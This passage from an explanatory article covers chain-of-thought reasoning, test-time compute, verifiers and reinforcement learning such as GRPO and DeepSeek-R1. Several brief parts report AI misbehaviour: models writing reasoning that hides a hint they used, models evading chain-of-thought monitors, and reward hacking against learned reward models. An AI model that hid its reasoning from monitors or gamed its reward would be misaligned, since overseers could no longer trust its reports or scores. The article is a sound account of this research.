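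On hard problems, the answer clearly depends on the text of the chain of thought. A study by He and colleagues had four open reasoning models write their chains, edited the chains, and then made the models answer immediately. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, replacing the chain with filler lowered accuracy by 52 to 60 percentage points. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 82 points on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American math competition. Putting the chain's sentences in random order changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, but scrambling its tokens lowered accuracy as much as removing the chain.

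Sentence order hardly mattered, even if the steps build on one another, because the serial work is over by the end of the chain and the model only has to find the sentence that states the result. When Qwen3-32B kept the first half of its chain, it got 33% of the AIME problems right, and in 38% of them the answer already appeared in the half it kept. The experiment shows that the model needed the chain, but not that it needed every sentence in it.

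Chains of thought are less reliable at disclosing what influenced an answer. In their survey of earlier work, Brauer and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, who put hints in prompts and checked whether reasoning models mentioned using them. In many of the settings, the models did so less than 20% of the time, though the rate was much higher in others. A model that doesn't mention the hint can still write a step-by-step argument for the answer it took from it. That text may well have influenced the answer, but a reader would not learn from it why the model chose that answer.

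A chain is likely to be more informative when the model needs it. Emmons and colleagues, cited in the same survey, argue that on tasks where a model needs its chain of thought, it struggles to hide its reasoning from a monitor that reads the chain. But if a large model can multiply 47 by 36 in one pass, its written steps may have little to do with how it got 1692. Changing 282 to 292 in those steps would help to settle this. If the model still writes 1692, that step did not determine its answer.

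Readable activations would offer another check. Using a second language model, Brauer and colleagues recovered 82% to 94% of the hidden intermediate values in their filler experiments. They chose problems with clear intermediate values, so the method may work less well on open-ended reasoning.

### Drafts, critiques and tool calls

Multistage inference extends the chain of thought across several calls to the model. Let M be the model, θ its weights and q the question. A pipeline that drafts, critiques and revises computes

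draft d = M(q; θ)
critique c = M(q, d; θ)
revision r = M(q, d, c; θ)

Each call can have its own instructions, so the software can tell the model to act as a strict reviewer in the second call. All three calls use the same weights θ, unless the pipeline uses several models.

In a pipeline with a tool, the model writes a plan and a request, such as a search query or a short program. Other software carries out the request and adds the result to the context for the model's next call.

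| Stage | What the model reads | What the stage adds | Information from outside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | The question | A first answer | No |
| Critique | Question and draft | Suspected errors | No |
| Revision | Question, draft and critique | A second answer | No |
| Plan | The question | A plan and a tool request | No |
| Tool call | Nothing, since other software does the work | A search result or program output | Yes |
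| Final answer | Question, plan and tool result | An answer based on the result | No |

The question and the weights determine everything in the first three stages, apart from random choices in sampling. In the earlier example of the closed train line, the model may warn in its critique that timetables change, but it cannot report the closure if neither the prompt nor the weights contain that information. A search of the operator's website can provide it. A critique is still useful when the model had the information it needed but used it badly, for instance by adding two numbers wrongly.

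Repeating the calls does not train the model, because no call computes a gradient or changes θ. If the software deletes the draft and the critique, the earlier rounds have no effect on the next call, however many there were. Developers can save good revisions for a later training run, as they can with chats.

How much each stage writes also matters. He and colleagues prove that a pipeline with a fixed number of single forward passes has the same kind of limit as one pass. Three calls that each return one word therefore add little serial work. The limit does not apply to stages that write long chains of thought, because each such stage runs many passes.

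### Checking an answer with and without outside help

Whether a model can correct itself depends on the kind of mistake it makes. A second reading might catch a slip, but a model that has misunderstood the question may well misunderstand it again. Wei and colleagues examined 50 wrong answers to GSM8K problems from a model with 137 billion parameters. In 46%, the reasoning was almost right, with an arithmetic slip or one missing step. The other 54% contained serious errors of understanding or coherence.

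A chain of thought does not force the model to check its work. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a scratchpad stores intermediate results but does not test whether one step follows from another. Reasoning models often go back and revise earlier steps, but Hariri and colleagues observe that a model following a single line of reasoning can recover from an early mistake only by revising that line. Methods that vote among several answers or search over alternatives can abandon the line instead.

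Review can also lower accuracy. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly at first. If a review corrects 6 of the 20 wrong answers but makes 8 of the 80 right ones wrong, the total falls to 78. If it makes only 4 wrong, the total rises to 82. The more accurate the first answers are, the more selective the reviewer has to be. With a test that reliably identified the wrong answers, the model could leave the right ones alone, and the same 6 corrections would raise the total to 86.

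A theoretical result by He and colleagues helps explain why reviewing a bare answer is hard. If a problem needs long serial work and the draft gives only the conclusion, a critic that judges the draft in one pass would have to solve the problem in about one pass. A draft that shows all its steps is easier to check because the critic can compare each step with the ones before it. A critic that writes its own chain of thought can also redo the work.

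Tools get around some of these difficulties. In *PAL* (2022), the model turns a word problem into a Python program, and a computer runs it. This prevents arithmetic errors, provided the program is correct. Better prompts did not do the same on a version of GSM8K with larger numbers, where ordinary chain-of-thought solved 23.3% of the problems and examples with similarly large numbers raised this only to 23.8%. The program still had to break the problem into steps. When the prompt's sample programs put everything on a single line, accuracy fell to about the level of direct answers.

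Outside feedback is only as reliable as its source. A program that runs without errors may solve the wrong problem, and a website may be out of date. Hariri and colleagues warn that incomplete tests let some wrong answers pass. Another language model used as a judge may favor an answer because of its length or its position in the list.

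## What test-time compute means and how it is measured

A chain of thought, a second draft and a tool call all make a model run more forward passes before the user gets an answer. Researchers call this computation test-time compute, but they do not all count it the same way, so two papers that both report gains from "more test-time compute" may have measured different things.

### From test sets to test time

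The term comes from how researchers evaluate models. They split a collection of examples in two, train the model on one part, and hold back the other, the test set, to measure how the model does on examples it has not seen. For MATH, a collection of high-school competition problems, a common split uses 12,000 problems for training and 500 for testing. Training time was when developers adjusted the model's weights using the 12,000 problems, and test time was when they ran the finished model on the other 500.

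A trained model processes a test problem the same way it processes a customer's question, using forward passes with fixed weights. Researchers therefore came to use "test time" for any run of a trained model, including when someone asks a chatbot for a soup recipe.

Some published results on test-time compute depend on picking the best of several outputs by checking them against a test set's correct answers. A chatbot provider does not have correct answers to its users' questions, so its product could match those results only with another way to identify good outputs.

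### One question, four ways to count

Suppose a model with 70 billion weights receives a 1,000-token prompt. It could answer directly in 50 tokens. Instead, the software has it write eight separate solutions, each with 2,000 tokens of reasoning and a 50-token answer, and returns the most common answer. The eight solutions share one cached copy of the prompt. Each token takes about 140 billion operations. The test-time compute for this question could be any of the following.

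| Meaning | What it includes | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| All computation at inference | The prompt, the reasoning and the answers | 17,400 tokens, about 2,440 trillion operations |
| Computation beyond one direct answer | The same, minus the prompt and one 50-token answer | 16,350 tokens, about 2,290 trillion operations |
| Length of the chain of thought | The reasoning in one solution | 2,000 tokens |
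| Effort setting | A level that the user or developer selects | "High", for instance |

Engineers buying hardware need the first figure, while researchers who study reasoning usually mean the second or the third. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the post that introduced the reasoning model o1, equates test-time compute with time spent thinking. It also refers to a "maximal test-time compute setting", which is the fourth meaning. A setting does not fix the amount of compute, because a model at the same setting can write a few hundred tokens for an easy question and many thousands for a hard one.

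A company's total inference bill is a separate measure, because it grows when more customers arrive, even if the model uses no more compute on each question. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) separates this serving volume from repeated sampling, where the model answers one question several times to get a better result.

### Scaling and learning at test time

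Hariri and colleagues use "test-time scaling" to mean how a system's performance varies with its inference budget. Many researchers also use the term for methods that spend a larger budget, and "inference scaling" usually means the same.

Other papers define the term differently. *Understanding the Role of Training Data in Test-Time Scaling* (Javanmard, Mirzasoleiman and Mirrokni, 2025) uses it only for longer chains of thought. *Are We Scaling the Right Thing?* (Zhao, Lv and colleagues, 2025) includes supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning among the techniques of test-time scaling. Such training can help a model use a long chain of thought well, but it changes the weights before any user asks a question. When a paper attributes a higher score to test-time scaling, readers therefore need to check whether the weights also changed.

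There is more disagreement about what "test-time learning" means. In *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) use the term for any process in which a deployed system updates a "writable state" with information from its inputs or from feedback, and then uses the updated state. Weights, prompts and external memory all count as writable states. They exclude the key-value cache because it changes in every ordinary run. They use "scaling" for cases where a system spends more computation on a question and typically keeps nothing afterward.

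Others reserve "learning" for changes to the weights. The two usages classify some familiar cases differently.

| Process | Niu and colleagues | If learning means changing weights |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes a longer chain of thought | Test-time scaling | Inference |
| The software saves a note that a train line has closed and uses it in later chats | Test-time learning | Inference with stored text |
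| The system takes gradient steps on a user's document before it answers | Test-time learning | Learning |
| The developer trains the next version on old chats | Training, since the running system does not improve | Learning, but at training time |

In the second row, the two usages agree on the facts and differ only in the word.

### Three ways to spend a budget

At each point in an answer, the model could write many different tokens next, so its possible answers form a tree. Each path from the prompt to an end marker is one complete answer. Hariri and colleagues divide test-time scaling into three types according to where in this tree a system uses its compute.

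The system can spend all its test-time compute on a single reasoning path. It can let the model write a longer chain of thought, block the end marker so that the model has to continue, or append a critique and ask for a revision. This is simple to run, but the system has no alternative answer to use if that path goes wrong.

It can also let the model complete several answers independently and then choose among them or combine them. Best-of-N and voting work this way.

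In the third type, the system compares partial answers and uses its remaining computation on the promising ones. Ideally, the score of a partial answer would be the probability that the model reaches a correct solution from there. A system can estimate this by having the model finish the partial answer several times and checking the results, or by training a second model to predict it. Dropping weak partial answers saves computation, but if the system drops every one that leads to a correct solution, it can't find that solution later. Learned scores usually can't guarantee that a partial answer is safe to drop. That requires a check proving that it can't lead to a correct solution, as when a partly filled sudoku already has two 7s in one row.

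Many real systems mix these types, for instance by searching over partial answers and then voting on the finished ones. For any of them, Hariri and colleagues describe performance with a budget curve. In slightly simplified notation:

G(B) = E[Uₓ(o_B(x))]

Here x is a question, o_B(x) is the system's output with budget B, and Uₓ scores that output, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. E is the average over all questions and over the random choices in sampling. With right-or-wrong scoring, G(B) is the expected accuracy at budget B. The budget may be a number of tokens, model calls or seconds. G(B) does not have to rise with the budget, and for some methods it falls.

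### Best-of-eight with good and bad verifiers

In best-of-N, the software samples N answers and returns the one that a verifier scores highest. Suppose a model solves a certain problem 20% of the time and the software samples eight answers independently. All eight are wrong with probability 0.8⁸ = 0.168, so the probability of at least one right answer is

pass@8 = 1 − (1 − 0.2)⁸ = 0.832

A perfect verifier picks out a correct answer whenever the model generates one. It raises accuracy from 20% for the model alone to 83% for the system.

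The 83% is for a single problem, and the figure can be much lower for a benchmark with an average success rate of 20%. If the model solves half of the problems on 40% of attempts and never solves the rest, its average is also 20%, but best-of-eight with a perfect verifier gets only 49%. Roberts and colleagues warn that using an average success rate in the formula therefore overestimates pass@k, and they instead model how difficulty varies across problems.

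Real verifiers also make mistakes, and the kind of mistake determines the shape of the curve. The next table compares three verifiers on the problem with a 20% success rate. The second passes every right answer and 10% of wrong ones, and the software picks at random among the answers that pass. The third ranks right answers above most wrong ones, but it gives its highest score to an odd wrong answer that the model writes 1% of the time.

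| Samples | Perfect verifier | Passes 1 in 10 wrong answers | Overrates one rare wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 8 | 83% | 66% | 77% |
| 16 | 97% | 71% | 83% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 71% | 37% |

The second verifier levels off at 71% because some of the answers that pass are always wrong, no matter how many the software samples. With the third, accuracy rises and then falls, because the verifier picks the overrated answer whenever it is in the set. That happens 8% of the time with eight answers and 63% of the time with 100. Hariri and colleagues cite several studies that found such declines with learned verifiers, because larger sets of answers made scoring errors more likely to decide the result.

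### When the most common answer is wrong

Without a verifier, the software can return the most common answer, a method researchers call self-consistency or majority voting. Hariri and colleagues prefer the term "plurality voting", since the winning answer may have less than half of the votes.

Suppose a model gives the right answer 20% of the time. If no wrong answer comes up more than 10% of the time, the right answer will almost certainly win a vote among 1,000 samples. But if the model tends to misread the question and gives one particular wrong answer 30% of the time, that answer gets about 300 votes and the right one about 200. Voting then almost always fails, even though a single sample is right 20% of the time. A perfect verifier would still succeed, because it could pick out one of the roughly 200 right answers.

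In OpenAI's results for o1 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, voting over 64 samples slightly lowered the biology score, from an average of 69.2% for single answers to 68.4%. In physics, voting raised the score from 92.8% to 94.2%. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

### What the o1 figures compare

OpenAI's post also reported results on the 2024 AIME math competition. Much stronger models have since appeared, but the figures are still useful because some mix the effects of training and inference while others separate them.

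| Model | Samples per problem | Selection | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1 | None | 12% |
| o1 | 1 | None | 74% |
| o1 | 64 | Most common answer | 83% |
| o1 | 1,000 | Learned scoring function | 93% |

The difference between 12% and 74% has at least two causes. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason, so its weights differ from GPT-4o's, and o1 also generates more reasoning before it answers. The comparison does not show how much each contributed.

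More sampling did not close the gap between GPT-4o and o1. In an appendix to the post, GPT-4o's score for single answers is 9.3% rather than 12%, a discrepancy that OpenAI does not explain. Voting over 64 samples raised that score by 4 points, to 13.4%. o1, which training had already made better at the first attempt, gained 9 points from the same procedure.

The scores of 74%, 83% and 93% come from one model and differ only in sampling and selection. To reach 93%, however, OpenAI also had to train the scoring function. The 93% result also used many more samples than the 83% result, so we cannot tell how much of the 10-point gain came from the better selection method.

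OpenAI also reported results on the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest, for a model it had trained further from o1. With 50 submissions per problem, the system scored 213 points when it selected its submissions carefully, compared with an average of 156 when they were chosen at random. When OpenAI raised the limit to 10,000 submissions, the model scored 362 points, enough for a gold medal, without any selection method, because the contest's grading in effect served as the verifier.

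### Matching the method to the difficulty

Shortly before OpenAI announced o1, *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) examined how best to spend a fixed inference budget. The researchers tested Google's PaLM 2-S* model on 500 test problems from the MATH benchmark. To measure difficulty, they had the model attempt each problem 2,048 times and sorted the problems into five levels by its success rate. They then compared methods with budgets of up to 256 answers per problem.

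In some of the methods, the model repeatedly revised its answer with its recent attempts in the context. In others, a verifier scored each step of a solution, and these scores guided a search. For example, a beam search with a budget of 16 might sample 16 possible first steps, keep the 4 with the highest scores, sample 4 continuations of each, and repeat until the solutions are complete.

Beam search beat best-of-N when the budget was small but often fell behind when it was large. On easy problems, a larger budget made beam search worse, apparently because it found solutions that the verifier scored too highly. Some of these solutions ended in repetitive steps, and others were only one or two steps long. On fairly hard problems, beam search did consistently better than best-of-N. Revision worked best on easy problems, where the first attempt was often nearly right. Harder problems needed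 a mixture of revisions and fresh attempts.

Snell and colleagues then picked the best method for each level of difficulty. With revisions, this outperformed best-of-N while using as little as a quarter of the computation, for example 64 samples instead of 256. With search, it nearly did the same. No method made much progress on the hardest fifth of the problems. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, 256 samples and a perfect verifier give only a 2.5% chance of success.

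The fourfold reduction in compute excludes the compute used to estimate difficulty. That estimate takes 2,048 attempts per problem, eight times the largest budget in the comparison. Snell and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest reusing those samples for the search or training a model to predict difficulty directly.

The methods also needed extra training, because prompting alone did not make the model good at revising or checking its work. The researchers fine-tuned one model to revise answers and another to verify them. The revision model had learned from sequences of wrong answers followed by a right one, and in use it changed about 38% of right answers to wrong ones, so the system needed a vote or a verifier to choose among the revisions.

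### A small model that thinks longer or a large one that doesn't

Snell and colleagues also compared their model with one about 14 times larger, allowing both the same total computation for pretraining and inference. Let D_p be the number of pretraining tokens and D_i the number of tokens that the model will generate in use. A model with N weights needs about 6N·D_p operations for pretraining and 2N·D_i for inference. A model with M times as many weights needs M times as much of both. If the small model spends all the savings on inference, it can multiply its inference computation by

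M + 3(M − 1)·D_p/D_i

With M = 14, the result depends heavily on how much people will use the model. If it generates 0.16 tokens for every pretraining token, the small model can use about 258 times as much computation on each answer as it would on a single attempt. If it generates 22 tokens for every pretraining token, the factor is only about 16, because the computation saved in pretraining is spread over many more answers.

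The small model generally did better on easy and medium problems, and when there were few answers to generate. The larger model usually did better on the hardest problems, and on harder ones when there were many answers to generate. Extra inference could therefore replace some but not all pretraining.

The comparison favored the small model in three ways. The larger model gave a single answer with no additional inference, the formula omits the compute used to train the verifier and the revision model, and the researchers used the correct answers to sort the problems by difficulty.

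Snell and colleagues compared existing models. A developer who knows in advance that a system will sample many answers can also train a different model from the start. A common rule of thumb recommends about 20 training tokens per weight, but it ignores the compute used for inference. Roberts and colleagues used 106 small models to look for the best combination of model size, training data and number of samples with fixed training and inference budgets.

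One test was LAMBADA, in which a model predicts the last word of a passage. The rule of thumb led to a model with 455 million weights. Within the experiment's budgets, that model could train on about 9 billion tokens and draw two samples per question, while a model with 37 million weights could train on about 115 billion tokens and draw 27 samples. The small model produced at least one right answer for 49.9% of the questions, compared with 27.3% for the larger one. The best heavily trained small models also did better on the other seven tasks, and they kept their lead after fine-tuning.

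These scores count a question as solved if any sample is right, so a product would need a very good verifier to get the same benefit. All the models had fewer than a billion weights and the tasks were simple, so the recommendation for large models is an extrapolation. Developers already train small models for much longer than the rule suggests to make serving cheaper. Meta, for example, trained Llama 2 7B on 2 trillion tokens, nearly 290 per weight.

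### When longer reasoning makes the answer worse

Extra reasoning can do harm even without a faulty verifier. Javanmard and colleagues studied this in a transformer with a single simplified attention layer, which is simple enough to analyze exactly. The model has to find the hidden weights of a linear formula from examples in the prompt. At test time it writes an estimate, reads it back and improves it, so each written step is one round of correction.

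For example, suppose a single hidden weight has a true value of 1 and the model's first estimate is 0. If each step corrects half of the remaining error, the estimates are 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, and more steps bring them closer to 1. If each step instead moves the estimate by 2.5 times the remaining error, the estimates are 2.5, −1.25 and 4.375, each further from 1 than the last. Training determines the size of the correction, which can be too large when a feature is prominent in the test problem but was rare in the training data. Javanmard and colleagues interpret such features as skills and conclude that more test-time compute can hurt performance when the training data lack the skills a task needs. They confirmed their findings with experiments on the larger GPT-2 architecture.

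When the training data do cover the task, longer reasoning can replace some of what training would otherwise have to provide. The main term in their bound on the error is

d·(1 + n/(1 + H))^(−2k)

for d hidden weights, n examples in each training prompt, k reasoning steps and a task of hardness H. With nine equally strong features, H = 9. If the training prompts contain 30 examples each, one step multiplies the bound by 1/16. With only 10 examples per prompt, the model needs two steps to get the same result.

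The analysis covers a toy problem solved by repeated numerical correction, whereas chatbots reason in words. Still, it provides a clear mechanism by which the same extra steps can help on one task and hurt on another. Javanmard and colleagues also cite evidence that language models write needlessly long answers to simple problems and do too little reasoning on hard ones.

### Tokens, seconds and cost

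Measuring compute in tokens or in time can change which method looks best. *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared one long chain of thought with voting among shorter ones, using a reasoning model with 32 billion weights on MATH-500. Both methods reached about 83% accuracy. The long chain needed about 2,500 tokens and voting about 22,000, but voting was 1.6 times faster.

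Voting was faster because the hardware can generate the next token of 16 solutions in almost the same time as the next token of one, which is also why servers process requests in batches. A single chain gains nothing from this. Going from 1 to 16 parallel solutions raised accuracy by nearly 10% in almost the same time, while going to 64 added little. A busy server that already processes large batches has less spare capacity, so the additional solutions would compete with other users' requests.

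More hardware does not remove the wait either. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, spreading a model with 14 billion weights over four GPUs made it only about 1.7 times faster on average, which more than doubled the GPU time per token. They also found that accuracy rose with reasoning time and then flattened.

### Why a score belongs to a whole system

A benchmark score depends on the model, the prompt, the sampling settings, the search or selection rule, any verifier, the stopping rule and the budget. Hariri and colleagues argue that researchers should treat all of these together as the system under test. A researcher comparing two selection rules, for example, can apply both to the same stored answers so that differences in sampling don't affect the result.

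For interactive tasks such as games, the system also includes a harness, the software that passes observations to the model, carries out its actions and manages its context. Suppose a model scores 60% with a harness that testers use for every model, and 90% with one its developer designed for it.

The 60% is the fairer figure for comparing models, because every model uses the same harness. The 90% shows what the model can do with software suited to it, which is relevant to customers whose product includes the same features. If someone published the lower score one month and the higher one the next, readers could easily mistake the 30-point difference for progress in the model.

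### What the EU AI Act counts as training

The distinction between training and inference also matters in law. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and it places additional duties on developers of such models. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens, which took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations by the usual estimate of 6 operations per weight per token.

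Recital 111 of the Act includes in this total all computation for activities meant to improve the model's capabilities before deployment, such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Recitals guide the interpretation of a law but are not binding by themselves. Generating synthetic data means running a trained model, so computation that an engineer would call inference can count as training compute. The same reasoning suggests including the computation used to sample answers during reinforcement learning.

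Suppose a developer trains a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens, using 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Before release, the developer has the model write 7 trillion tokens of practice material and trains it on them. The writing takes about 1.0 × 10²⁴ operations and the training 2.9 × 10²⁴, for a total of 10.2 × 10²⁴, just over the threshold. Without the operations used for writing, the total would have been below the threshold. If the model had instead written the 7 trillion tokens after release, in answer to customers' questions, the computation used to write them would not have counted toward the total.

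## How reinforcement learning differs from reasoning at inference

Reinforcement learning (RL) changes a model's weights, while reasoning at inference leaves them unchanged. In both, the model writes a long chain of thought, and a program may score the answer. RL uses that score in a gradient step, which changes the model for everyone who uses it later. At inference, the software may use the score to choose among answers.

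The comparison is easiest for RL with verifiable rewards, in which a program can check each answer, for example by comparing it with the known solution to a math problem or by running the model's code on a set of tests.

### One round of GRPO

Many developers use an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). "Policy" is the RL term for the model being trained. DeepSeek used GRPO to train R1 and described the procedure in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Each round has four steps.

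1. Sample a group. The model writes several answers to the same question. DeepSeek used 16 per question, at a temperature of 1 so that the answers would differ.
2. Score the group. A program gives each answer a reward, such as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Compute relative advantages. The software compares each answer's reward with the average for the group.
4. Update the weights. A gradient step makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable.

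For a group of G answers with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network to estimate how good a result to expect. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which makes training simpler and cheaper.

The update moves the weights θ so as to raise this objective, given here in slightly simplified notation:

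J(θ) = E[ (1/G) Σᵢ ( min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·Aᵢ) − β·Dᵢ ) ]

E is the average over questions and sampled groups. The ratio ρᵢ is the probability of answer i under the current weights, divided by its probability under the weights that generated it. The two probabilities differ because developers often make several updates with one set of answers. DeepSeek generated 8,192 answers at a time and split them into 16 batches, making one update per batch. By the last batch, the weights had changed 15 times since the model generated the answers.

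The clip function limits how much one set of answers can change the model. With ε = 0.2, the objective stops rising once a right answer has become 1.2 times as probable as it was. DeepSeek used a much looser limit, ε = 10, for the first RL stage of R1, because a tight limit removes the gradient for many tokens. The last term, Dᵢ, is a penalty that grows as the model moves away from a reference copy of itself. DeepSeek gave it a small weight, β = 0.001, and replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps.

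### Eight answers, two of them right

Suppose the model writes eight answers to a problem and two are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58.

| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None to score | 0 |
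| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | None to score |

A rare success gets a large positive advantage, and a rare failure gets a large negative one. If all eight answers are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the average and the formula becomes 0/0. Training software treats this as zero, so the rewards give no learning signal.

To see what a reinforcement learning update does, suppose a model has a single weight w. It gives the right answer with probability sigmoid(w) and otherwise gives one particular wrong answer. With w = −1.10, it is right 25% of the time. If two of its eight attempts are right, a simplified GRPO step, with a learning rate of 1 and no clipping or penalty, moves w to −0.67, and the model is then right 34% of the time. The update used only the scores of the model's own attempts, without a solution to copy.

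Hard problems often produce no learning signal. If the model solves a problem on 1% of attempts, a group of 16 attempts contains no right answer 85% of the time. At a success rate of 0.1%, that figure is 98%.

The training signal is also coarse, because a reward for the final answer gives one advantage to the whole output. If a model makes a mistake halfway through and still reaches the right answer, the update makes the mistake more probable along with the rest of the output.

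### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek tested how far this kind of training could go without examples of good reasoning. It started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model, and skipped supervised fine-tuning. It prompted the model to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. A rule-based program gave equally weighted rewards for a correct answer and for following this format. DeepSeek did not use a learned reward model for these tasks because it had found that using one in large-scale RL leads to reward hacking, where the model being trained gets high scores without doing the task properly.

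Each training step used 32 questions with 16 answers each, for a total of 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps. This training produced R1-Zero and raised the model's average score on the 2024 AIME from 15.6% to 77.9%, according to the paper's current version. When DeepSeek took the most common of 16 answers to each question, the score was 86.7%. That last gain came from inference alone, since taking the most common answer didn't change the weights.

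The answers also became longer during training, with the model using hundreds to thousands of tokens to explore and check its work, although the reward did not favor length. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) suggests that long chains of thought reach the right answer more often.

If a group has eight long answers, four of them right, and eight short ones, two of them right, the long answers have an average advantage of +0.26 and the short ones −0.26. The update therefore favors longer answers. Wen and colleagues think this may also be why reasoning models write too much about easy problems.

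The limit on answer length also affected accuracy. DeepSeek limited answers to 32,768 tokens until training step 8,200 and then doubled the limit. Accuracy and answer length both jumped at that point.

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought. DeepSeek therefore began training R1 on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning. It then alternated RL with supervised fine-tuning and added a reward for keeping to one language. This reward slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people preferred the result.

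### RL and chain of thought on the four questions

| | Chain of thought | RL with verifiable rewards |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | Context and activations | Weights |
| What drives the change | The question and the tokens so far; no reward | Rewards, which the software turns into advantages and a gradient step |
| How long it lasts | While the text is in the context | Until developers train the model again or restore an old copy |
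| Who shares it | One conversation | All users of the new version |

If a model multiplies 47 by 36 in steps during an RL run and earns a reward, the update makes it somewhat more likely to split up multiplications this way. A later user may then get a better answer to 47 × 37, even though the steps for 47 × 36 are no longer in the model's context.

### Trial, error and reward without learning

A language model can try a task, fail, get feedback and do better while its weights stay fixed. People often recognize learning by these same outward signs.

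*DeepSeek-R1* shows an intermediate version of R1-Zero working on the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x. The model squares both sides and rearranges, then writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and starts again. DeepSeek reports that the use of "wait" increased suddenly during training and sees this as a sign of a new way of reasoning.

When a model writes a first attempt at a problem, expresses doubt about it and tries again, all of that text is in one context and is written with the same weights. During training, software can then score the answer and change the weights. If the finished model wrote the same text for a user, its weights wouldn't change, and it could start the same problem the same way the next day.

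Best-of-N sampling adds a reward at inference but leaves the model's weights unchanged. If a reward model correctly scores the eight answers from before, two of which are right, best-of-eight returns a right answer to the user and discards the rest. GRPO uses the same scores to compute advantages and update the weights, but no user receives an answer. If 25% of the model's sampled answers were right before best-of-eight, the same share will be right afterward, however many users it has served this way.

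Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in their survey of search methods, *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning*. They write that RL builds the reward into the model's weights, whereas a search at inference uses the reward only to guide the system through one problem and then discards it. A coding assistant works in the second way when it runs tests, reads the error messages and edits its program until the tests pass, unless developers later train on the session.

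OpenAI wrote of o1, "It learns to recognize and correct its mistakes." The passage begins with "Through reinforcement learning", so "learns" refers to training. In a chat, o1 doesn't learn from each mistake it makes, but applies what it learned in training by writing a correction into its context. OpenAI also charted the effects of training and inference separately. Accuracy rises with the amount of reinforcement learning in one chart and with the time the model spends thinking in the other.

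### Training runs contain inference

An RL update differs from a chain of thought, but every RL run depends on inference. The model samples complete outputs, called rollouts, for scoring, and generates them with forward passes and fixed weights, as it would for a user. Since training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as generating it, inference makes up about a quarter of the arithmetic in a simple RL run. Inference can take a larger share of the time because the model generates each answer one token at a time.

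During rollouts, a model can also use tools and so affect systems outside the training run, as in an incident at OpenAI on 20 September 2026.

How a model reasons at inference also depends on RL. A pretrained model can write a chain of thought, but RL makes it more likely to write a long one, check its steps and start again after a failure. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this in a model with 4 billion weights in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. On AIME problems, its average answer grew from 3,248 tokens to 6,504 after RL. Its use of the word "wait" rose from about 0.3 times per answer to 5.7.

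As in the comparison of GPT-4o with o1, the difference between a model's scores before and after RL reflects both new weights and longer answers. Limiting both versions to the same number of tokens does not fully separate these effects, since a model can learn to reason in a way that only works if it has enough tokens to finish.

### How good outputs become training data

Developers can also train on a model's best outputs without using an algorithm like GRPO. In STaR, a 2022 method by Zelikman and colleagues, the model writes solutions to many problems, and the developers fine-tune it on those that reach the right answer, then repeat the process. When the model fails, they show it the right answer and ask for reasoning that leads to it, which provides training examples for problems the model could not solve alone.

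Sampling and filtering don't change a model's weights, so the model learns from them only when developers train it on the texts they kept. This fine-tuning uses the ordinary next-token loss, but the reward still affects it because developers use the reward to select the training texts. The result resembles an RL update that weights all correct answers equally and ignores wrong ones. GRPO also uses the wrong answers, by making them less probable.

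Expert iteration extends this idea to search. A system uses a lot of computation to find better solutions than the model usually writes, trains the model to imitate them, and then searches again with the improved model. If best-of-eight raises a model's accuracy from 20% to 83% on some problem, training on the selected answers can move part of that gain into the weights, so the model may succeed more often on its first attempt. The survey by Wei and colleagues describes such methods as turning compute-intensive deliberation at inference into lasting knowledge. If the verifier accepts a bad solution, however, the model trains on that too.

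In distillation, a different and usually stronger model, called the teacher, writes long solutions, and the student learns to predict them token by token. Only the student's weights change. DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller reasoning models. According to Wen and colleagues, DeepSeek had less success when it applied R1-Zero's training directly to a model with 32 billion weights, while distillation worked well.

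The source of the training text helps explain the difference between distillation and RL. GRPO can reinforce only solutions that the weak model writes itself, while distillation can train it to imitate a teacher's solutions that it would almost never have written.

### When the base model gets more attempts

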